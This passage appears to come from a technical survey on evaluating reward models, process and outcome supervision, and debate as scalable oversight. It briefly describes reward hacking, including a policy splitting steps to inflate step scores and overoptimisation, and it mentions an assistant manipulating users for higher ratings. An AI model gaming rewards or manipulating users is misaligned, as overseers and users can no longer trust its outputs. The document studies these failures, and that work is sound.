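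Significance tests also need adjusting when there are many comparisons. A table of 21 models contains 210 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still find about ten significant differences on average. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the leader beats each of the other 20 can divide the 5% by 20, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each gap must then exceed about 3.0 standard errors rather than 1.96. On RewardBench 2, with Wang's rule, this raises the required gap from about 2.3 points to about 3.6.

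The most direct remedy is to choose the model on one set of prompts and measure it on another, which is similar to Shah and Li's remedy for best-of-N. An ordinary interval then applies to the second score. Splitting an existing benchmark in half widens the interval by about 40%, from about ±2.3 points to about ±3.3 on RewardBench 2. For repeated runs or seeds, the evaluator can avoid the problem without new prompts by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting their average rather than their maximum.

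## Checking whether benchmark scores predict results in use

Developers use benchmarks to choose the reward model that will give the best results in selection or training. To check whether a benchmark can identify that model, an evaluator scores many reward models on it, uses each one for selection or training, and compares their ranking by benchmark score with their ranking by final results. The generator, prompts and training settings have to stay the same throughout. The evaluator also needs a measure of the final results that doesn't depend on the reward models being compared, such as answer keys or users' votes.

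Training runs are expensive, so most checks that use reinforcement learning cover fewer than 20 reward models, and their correlations have wide confidence intervals. A correlation can also be high because the group mixes good reward models with terrible ones, even if the benchmark can't distinguish between the good ones, which is usually what a developer needs it to do.

### What accuracy should predict

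Wen and colleagues considered a simple case in which an output's true quality and the noise in its score are independent and normally distributed. In that case, pair accuracy determines how much a reward model will help. Their formula follows from a short geometric argument.

Take two outputs for the same prompt. Let $u$ be the difference in their quality and $w$ the difference in their scores, each divided by its standard deviation. If quality and score have correlation $r$, then so do $u$ and $w$, and

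$$w = ru + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,v$$

where $v$ is a standard normal variable independent of $u$. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when $u$ and $w$ have the same sign.

Now plot $(u, v)$ as a point on a plane. Because $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal variables, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The sign of $u$ changes across one line through the origin, the sign of $w$ changes across another, and the angle between the lines is $\arccos r$. The signs differ only in two opposite wedges between the lines, which take up $2\arccos r$ of the full $2\pi$. (In this derivation, π is the number 3.14 and not the base rate.) So

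$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Selection raises the average score, but only part of the rise reflects higher quality. For each extra point of score, expected quality rises by the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the noise is independent of quality, the covariance equals the variance of quality, and the ratio is $r^2$, the squared correlation between quality and score. The improvement in quality is a fraction $r$ of what a perfect reward model would achieve with the same candidates.

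| Pair accuracy | Share of the score gain that is real ($r^2$) | Share of a perfect model's improvement ($r$) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

For example, if quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 75%. The best of 16 outputs by score is then on average 2.5 points above the mean score but only 1.25 points above the mean quality. With a perfect reward model, it would be 1.77 points above the mean quality. The last column also flattens towards the top, so two good reward models with clearly different accuracies may give quite similar results.

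The assumptions fail if accuracy varies between prompts. A reward model that is perfect on half the prompts and guesses on the other half has an average accuracy of 75%, but it delivers only 50% of a perfect model's improvement, rather than the 71% expected under the assumptions. The assumptions also fail if errors are rare but very large, as in the earlier example where one wrong answer in 1,000 ruined best-of-N selection at large N.

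A reward model's errors may also depend on a feature such as answer length. If length is unrelated to quality in a fixed set of candidates, a preference for long answers acts much like noise. During training, however, the policy can learn to write increasingly long answers, well beyond the lengths at which anyone measured the reward model's accuracy. This is one way the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured can arise.

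### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 selection

For their best-of-N check, Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Tulu trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven tests covering mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the researchers graded only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Across the reward models, the average grade had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

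Scores in individual domains also correlated with the results, most strongly in Factuality. Scores in the mathematics domain predicted results on mathematics and programming particularly well. Focus and Ties had weaker correlations, probably because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

Using a fairly weak generator helped. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but too many of their 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. Results on the seven tests then stopped correlating even with one another. Benchmark scores will therefore probably predict less for a developer whose generator already answers most prompts correctly, at least on prompts of that difficulty.

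### RewardBench 2 and PPO

The PPO experiments started from the same Tulu model and used 17 reward models. The researchers scored each trained policy by its average over nine tests, on which the Tulu model scored 54.1 before PPO training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, PPO prompts like those in their training data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
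| Built on Tulu, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on a different preference collection | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Results levelled off in the first group. The reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one with 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8. Reward models in the last two groups had some of the highest benchmark scores, but their policies were worse.

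A single correlation hides this pattern. In the published figures, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models. It falls to 0.21 without the model that scored 6.1, and to −0.72 without the three models trained on flipped preferences. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results is 0.91 across all 17 models and 0.87 without the lowest scorer.

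Three of the reward models allow a cleaner comparison because they shared preference data and training settings but differed in the model they were built on. The one built on Llama scored 69.4 on RewardBench 2, while the two built on Tulu scored 60.0 and 59.1. The Llama-based reward model was also slightly better at best-of-16, but the policy trained with it using PPO scored 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for the policies trained with the Tulu-based ones. The underlying models were closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from the same base model.

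Malik and colleagues don't establish why the mismatch hurts. The Llama-based reward models can't have been bad at ranking the policy's initial outputs, because they picked the best ones in best-of-16 sampling, where the candidates came from the same Tulu model. They may have given typical outputs scores that were too close together, or misjudged outputs that the policy produced only later in training. Lowering the penalty for drifting didn't close the gap.

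This evidence comes from one policy and only five mismatched reward models. But the problem also appears on the original RewardBench, where those five models have the highest scores of the 17.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues checked their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, against human votes. They used nine reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes a chosen answer more probable relative to a rejected one without sampling new answers during training.

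The Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer that a reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. The researchers used the same random places for all nine reward models, so differences between the training sets came only from the rankings. They then put the nine trained models and three untrained ones on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

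The table gives each trained model's Arena score and two accuracies from *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, LMArena's own summary of the work. The first is agreement with users' votes on hard prompts, and the second is accuracy in picking the correct answer from a pair in which the other is incorrect.

| Reward model | Agreement with votes, hard prompts | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score after training |
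|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

The untrained Llama model scored 1178, so training with the last four reward models brought no measurable benefit. The intervals are about 10 points either way. A 44-point gap, the difference between the top and bottom of the table, means users would prefer the higher-scoring model about 56% of the time.

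Accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. Using each reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories rather than its average raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. In the correctness tests, mathematics was the most informative subject, and AUC was an informative metric across all subjects.

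Other measures were much worse predictors. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank 20 language models, but how well that ranking matched the users' ranking had almost no correlation with training results. On hard prompts, for example, Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the language models almost exactly as users did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, yet it agreed with individual votes least often of the nine reward models. Errors on single answers can average out over thousands of comparisons between two language models, but they still affect DPO because it learns from single answers.

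Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that scored well on it. The nine models' RewardBench scores therefore varied little, so other differences between the models could easily reverse their order.

The positive result for the new benchmark is also fragile. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers examined many combinations of measures and categories before identifying the best ones. Removing the two Athene models, which Frick and three co-authors had helped to develop, lowers the correlation on hard prompts from 0.71 to 0.28, according to the figures in the table.

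### Benchmarks that match the task

A general benchmark may fail to predict results in use because it measures the wrong skill. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in ten languages that tests whether reward models prefer answers suited to a particular culture. They compared it with M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench.

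One study used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu starting policy with GRPO, then tested the trained policies on cultural knowledge and behaviour. Scores on the cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in test results, while scores on the translated benchmark explained less than 10%. The contrast was similar when 20 reward models were used for best-of-16 sampling.

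The 17 reward models were built on various base models, so a benchmark can still predict results across different base models when the reward models also differ a lot in the relevant skill. But the benchmark and the final tests both reward culturally appropriate answers, which makes a strong correlation easier to get than on a broad set of tasks. Even a benchmark that matches the final task doesn't guarantee a clear result, and Ma and colleagues didn't get one when they tested six reward models on personal preferences.

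### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy can also fail to predict training results because, as Razin and colleagues proved, training is slow when a policy's likely outputs all have nearly the same score. PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms raise the probability of outputs that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of those that score below it, so nearly equal scores provide little training signal.

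Consider an invented policy that gives four kinds of answer to a prompt, and two reward models, L and S.

| Answer | Probability | Score from L | Score from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fair | 30% | 0.01 | 0 |
| Good | 19.9% | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Excellent | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

L ranks all six pairs correctly, while S gets one wrong. But the good answer scores only 0.012 above the policy's average under L, compared with 0.67 under S, so each good answer the policy samples pushes it towards such answers more than 50 times as hard under S as under L. L scores the excellent answer far above the rest, but the policy produces it only once in 1,000 samples.

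Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over outputs sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs, and it is about 0.001 for L and 0.11 for S. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this lower bound ten times larger. The bound applies to raising true quality as well as the reward model's own score.

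Reward variance depends on the policy, so which reward model is best also depends on the policy. If a stronger policy gave the excellent answer 20% of the time, L's variance would rise to about 0.16, and L could work well for training that policy. Razin and colleagues' proof uses a more extreme case, where each of two reward models rewards a different excellent answer and each policy can produce only one of them.

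The problem doesn't affect best-of-N. It may matter somewhat less for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so enlarges small differences in score, along with any noise in them.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with the six reward models described earlier. The five ordinary ones had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The perfectly accurate one, whose scores they had squeezed together, had a variance of 0.11 and raised true quality more slowly. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect reward model beat ArmoRM, which supplied the true preferences and had a variance of 0.26.

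After one training pass, the improvement in true quality had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures are rough because they come from only six reward models. The advantage of high variance faded with longer training, because quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

A second experiment used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train several Pythia and Llama policies of up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it improved the most by its own scoring, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true quality. A developer therefore has to check both accuracy and variance.

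### Errors that do not matter in training

In the example above, S wrongly prefers the poor answer to the fair one. This does little harm because both scores are below the policy's average, so training makes both answers less common. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of which errors matter. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces are also mostly harmless.

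Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1, and the policy gives the mediocre answer much more often than the best one. If it is trained on the true rewards, the policy first learns to give the mediocre answer most of the time, and it may then take a very long time to switch to the best one. In simulations, a reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1 led the policy to the best answer sooner.

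Shang and colleagues used this theory to develop a revised accuracy measure, *harm-aware accuracy*, which counts a comparison as a success if every rejected output scores below either the preferred output or the policy's average score. They tested it with 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. ArmoRM again supplied the true rewards.

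The revised measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy. It also usually lowered *regret*, the percentage of the best available improvement that a developer loses by picking the reward model that scores highest. If the best reward model would raise quality by 10 points and the chosen one raises it by 8, regret is 20%. But the correlations with training results were all below 0.4, and some were negative.

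Harm-aware accuracy also passes a reward model that ranks the rejected output above the preferred one, as long as it scores both below the policy's average. Both scores could often fall below that average on a benchmark whose answers come from weaker models than the policy, so a developer should look at ordinary accuracy as well.

### Generative reward models and rubrics

Recent work has extended these checks to generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. They then used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

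RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B gave about equally accurate verdicts, but RRM-32B's reasons were more often rejected. Gemini 3 Pro compared the reasons for each correct verdict with a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, it rejected the reasons behind 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. In a typical case, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge may learn to add bullet points.

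Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound. Across their reward models, this stricter score correlated with training results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Much of that gap comes from RRM-32B. It isn't among the six reward models whose results they tabulate, and for those six the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Checking the reasons still helps, and it would have flagged the reward model that failed, but ordinary accuracy predicted training results better than the first set of correlations suggests.

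In *rubric-based* training, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total is the reward. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two judges for science questions: an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts, and a simple classifier that read the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

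The small judge had an F1 of 0.835 against GPT-4o's verdicts on stored answers, averaged over the two verdict classes, and the large judge had 0.609. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the small judge and to 0.594 with the large one. The judge that did better on stored answers thus also produced the better policy, and it needed less than a tenth of the judging time. However, the policies' rubric scores differed by only 0.049, compared with a difference of 0.226 in the judges' F1.

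*RubricArmor* (2026) tests the models that write rubrics. Its own rubric writer did best on benchmarks of rubric quality, and its rubrics also produced the best policy for each of three Qwen starting models, even after adjusting for length and style. This is encouraging, but agreement about the best rubric writer is little evidence that the benchmarks rank the others correctly.

### Choosing a reward model for selection or training

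For best-of-N, a developer can reasonably start with the reward models that score highest on a benchmark covering the intended task. The final choice should be based on tests with the developer's own prompts and generator. Running several reward models over the same stored outputs takes little compute and directly measures the quality of the outputs each one selects.

For training, a benchmark is better used to rule out poor reward models than to rank good ones. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, any score of about 50 or higher on RewardBench 2 was good enough if the reward model matched the policy, though that threshold may not carry over to other policies. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

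The developer should then sample outputs from the starting policy, put the candidate reward models' scores on a common scale, and measure both accuracy and reward variance. A reward model that does badly on either is a poor choice. If a reward model is generative, a sample of its reasons for correct verdicts is also worth reading.

Evaluators can then test the two or three finalists in short training runs and score the results with answer keys or human judges. They can't choose between the finalists by reward alone, since it rose steadily in both of Lai and colleagues' runs. The runs also need to be long enough to reveal a later decline, because a reward model with high variance can produce better results than another early in training but worse results by the end.

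## Comparing process supervision, outcome supervision and debate

Developers must choose a supervision scheme as well as a reward model. *Process supervision* labels each step of a solution, *outcome supervision* labels only the result, and in *debate* two models argue before a judge, whose verdict becomes the label. Schemes are harder to compare than reward models because they tend to differ in their data, labelling costs and extra model calls, any of which can affect the results.

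To compare two schemes for training reward models, an evaluator should label the same outputs under both, spend the same amount on labels, and have both reward models choose among the same number of candidates from the same generator. Any judge should see the same problem and background material under every scheme. An evaluator can rarely keep both the outputs and the cost equal, because an answer key makes outcome labels almost free. For the price of step labels on 1,000 solutions, a developer could get outcome labels on many thousands. Labelling the same outputs measures the value of the extra detail in step labels, while spending the same amount shows which scheme produces the better reward model for the money.

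Separating the labels from the models, as *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) does, is also useful because developers can train a process reward model from outcome labels alone.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision. It used a 70-billion-parameter language model and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, the researchers trained it on those with the right final answer, and they then repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. At test time, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and selected one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

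| Supervision of the generator | Method of selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process and outcome supervision gave similar final-answer errors. With 1,319 test problems, gaps of one or two points are hard to distinguish from noise. Outcome supervision needed only one to four tokens of labels per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But the generator trained on outcomes reached right answers through faulty steps much more often. In one example, it correctly answered that a man needs 12 face masks for two days, but one of its steps reads "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

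The figures for faulty steps are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model, and the two raters who marked each solution often disagreed. In the first row, both raters found an error in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. The gap between the two generators appears with both selection methods, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The last two rows don't compare outcome labels with step labels on equal terms, because the process reward model was trained on both. Uesato and colleagues started it from the outcome reward model, then trained it further on 1,560 solutions that people had marked step by step. It still did only slightly better than the outcome reward model.

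One reason may be that the outcome reward model had already learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where bad steps are more likely to lead to a good outcome. For example, an assistant might manipulate users into giving higher satisfaction ratings.

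### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that process supervision improved final answers too. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and had each reward model choose one. The process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. By Wang's rule for paired results, the 5.8-point gap between the reward models has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also widened as the number of solutions per problem grew.

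The cause of the gap is less clear, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome reward model trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. The process reward model trained on PRM800K, which was about a tenth of the size and contained mostly wrong answers because the researchers had used active learning to choose which solutions people labelled. The larger training set should have helped the outcome reward model, while active learning should have helped the process reward model, since a later experiment suggested that it made each label worth about 2.6 randomly chosen ones. We can't tell from the main result how far these advantages cancelled out.

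The labels also differed in accuracy, since only the outcome labels came from an answer checker, which accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues could not afford to repeat the experiment with human labels, so they used their large process reward model to label solutions. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled each set in three ways: step by step with the large model, as whole solutions with the same model, and as whole solutions with an answer checker. They then trained small reward models that differed only in these labels and had each one choose among 500 candidate solutions.

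Step labels gave clearly better results at every training set size. This is much stronger evidence than the main comparison because the training solutions, generator and number of candidates were the same. Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked better than labels from the answer checker, so right answers reached by faulty reasoning had probably made the outcome reward model worse in the main experiment.

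In both experiments, the step labels stopped at the first error. For a correct solution, process and outcome supervision therefore provide the same information: every step is correct. For an incorrect solution, process supervision also gives the position of the first mistake. If a solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, its position gives log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information. When 30% of solutions are correct, an outcome label carries 0.9 bits on average, and the position adds another 2.3 bits. When 90% are correct, the position adds only 0.3 bits. Step labels should therefore help most on problems that the generator usually gets wrong.

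Stopping at the first error also makes the human effort similar for process and outcome supervision when there is no answer key, because a person has to look for a mistake either way. When there is a key, outcome labels take far less effort, so the experiment measures the value of the extra information in process labels but doesn't show whether it is worth the extra effort.

Lightman and colleagues believe that scale explains why their results differ from the earlier results of Uesato and colleagues. They found that a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison the earlier work had made.

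### Whether step labels are needed

Human step labels are expensive, so several groups have tried to train process reward models without them. Many of these studies use Math-Shepherd as a step-labelled baseline. But Math-Shepherd labels each step by whether trial completions from it reach the right final answer, so its labels are based on outcomes too.

This changes how some striking results should be interpreted. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) derives step scores from a reward model trained only on whole solutions. Adding Math-Shepherd's automatically generated step labels did not improve it further, but that is weak evidence about human step labels. *FreePRM* (2025) treats every step as correct if the final answer is right and as incorrect if it is wrong, with an extra category for doubtful cases. It reports an F1 of 53.0% on ProcessBench, the benchmark of faulty steps,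 compared with 28.9% for a "fully supervised" baseline. That baseline is probably a Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd labels, which has the same published score. In the Qwen researchers' earlier experiment, a model trained on human step labels scored 56.5%.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the idea that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. Their model estimates, after each step, the probability $p_t$ that the solution already contains an error. It then combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution, which training compares with the outcome label:

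$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The weights favour the steps that look worst. If the three estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the combined prediction is 0.87 with α = 0.2, close to the highest estimate, and 0.54 with α = 1. Taking only the highest estimate worked badly, because the model learned to judge only the complete solution and gave meaningless scores to the earlier steps.

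With the same Qwen model and the same solutions, this method had an average F1 of 40.2% on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8% for Math-Shepherd's step labels. In best-of-N selection, the averages were 55.2% and 53.8%. As in the Qwen researchers' experiment, a large difference in the ability to find errors came with only a small difference in best-of-N results.

Jia and colleagues also compared outcome labels with human step labels on the same PRM800K solutions, and the two gave nearly equal F1 scores. This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn to find errors without anyone marking their position. However, they made the outcome labels by combining the human step labels, so no solution was labelled correct if it reached the right answer through faulty steps, and the labels saved no human effort. The similar scores also depend on α = 0.2, the value that did best on the benchmark.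 With ordinary final-answer labels, Jia and colleagues say their method still lags behind models trained on human step labels.

A compromise is to use a few step labels and many outcome labels. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, used 20% of PRM800K and a larger set of outcome labels. For each step, their model estimates the probability that it breaks a valid line of reasoning and the probability that it repairs a broken one. Suppose the reasoning so far is valid with probability 0.9, and the next step has a break probability of 0.3 and a repair probability of 0.5. The probability that the reasoning is valid after that step is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. Repairs matter because newer models often correct their own mistakes, and labels that stop at the first error can't record those corrections.

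Gan and colleagues report that their model improves on Qwen's process reward model by an average of 5.6% when the scores guide a search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. The two models differ in base model and training data as well as method, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of mixing labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. It trains a judge to write a verdict on every step and one on the whole solution, but rewards it only for the overall verdict.

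Step scores can also do harm when they are part of a policy's reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that weighted the average step score at 40% and the verdict on the whole solution at 60%. It performed worst of the methods compared, because the policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If one step in four is wrong, the average is 75%. Splitting each of the three correct steps into four raises it to 12 out of 13, or 92%, without fixing the error. A method that used step scores more selectively had the best average accuracy, 44.0%, about three points above a reward based on the verdict alone.

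### Judge accuracy and the consultancy baseline

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Equally capable debaters defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, which can be a person or a model. A debater has a reason to tell the truth if its opponent could expose a lie.

Most experiments measure *judge accuracy*, the share of questions on which the judge chooses the right answer. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenter assigns the answer, which is wrong half the time.

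That half is a base rate $q$, the share of questions on which the adviser argues for the right answer. If the judge's true and false positive rates are $t$ and $f$, its accuracy is $qt + (1-q)(1-f)$, the same formula as for a verifier.

| Judge | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50% | 90% |
| Accepts 95% of right answers, 85% of wrong ones | 55% | 87% |
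| Accepts 90% of right answers, 60% of wrong ones | 65% | 85% |
| Ignores the adviser and is right 70% of the time | 70% | 70% |

The most gullible judge has the lowest accuracy in the first column and the highest in the second. Debate with 75% accuracy would beat consultancy for all four judges in the first column but for only one in the second. A more persuasive consultant also weakens the usual baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were therefore less accurate.

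When $q = 1/2$, the formula gives the judge's balanced accuracy. This is a reasonable measure of how well the judge can tell good advice from bad, but a poor estimate of how often someone would be right with a real assistant's help, because real assistants are usually meant to give the right answer.

Human judges have done better with debate than with the consultancy baseline. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

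The second study's direct comparison is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply about 92 judgements after debate and 80 after consultancy, so the 9-point gap in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The consultancy group's accuracy also started 10 points higher.

The starting accuracy was partly a choice too, because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. For example, a debate that corrected 40% of the judges who started out wrong and misled 15% of those who started out right would raise accuracy from 45% to 60%, but lower it from 80% to 76%. This may help explain the mixed results for language-model judges that began with high accuracy. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance.

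### Fairer baselines for debate

In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so its accuracy determines how often it defends the correct one, instead of that rate being fixed at half. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested this along with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given itself. The judge followed that debater less often than it followed an open consultant, so the verdicts were less likely to reward wrong answers. The judge did better with ordinary debate than when answering alone on some tasks but not others.

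Another baseline is double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. Comparing it with debate separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of letting them respond to each other. *Confirmation bias* notes that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in one earlier study.

In many debate experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, so debate gave the judge quotations from the passage as well as arguments. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

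Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, controlled for more of these differences. The judge always saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and nobody had to defend an answer they considered wrong. In both consultancy and debate, a proposer wrote and defended a solution, and the judge labelled it correct or incorrect. In debate, a critic also agreed or disagreed with the solution. The researchers used the same questions for both formats and compared the results with a paired test. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, which plain accuracy could reward.

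| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where it made no clear difference, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they compared only five pairings. Before adopting debate, a developer can easily check whether the critic has this advantage by running the critic and the judge separately on the same labelled solutions.

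With a simpler prompt for the judge, the consultancy score rose and the gain for the large Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, so evaluators should put equal effort into the prompts for each scheme. The researchers also removed the later rounds of argument and found no measurable loss. A single independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit with less compute, so it is a better baseline than consultancy for testing a longer debate.

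### Agent score difference

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to using judge accuracy as a metric. They consider a scheme where a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer on over 90% of a sample of GSM8K questions, so judge accuracy would be over 90% even though the judge provides no oversight.

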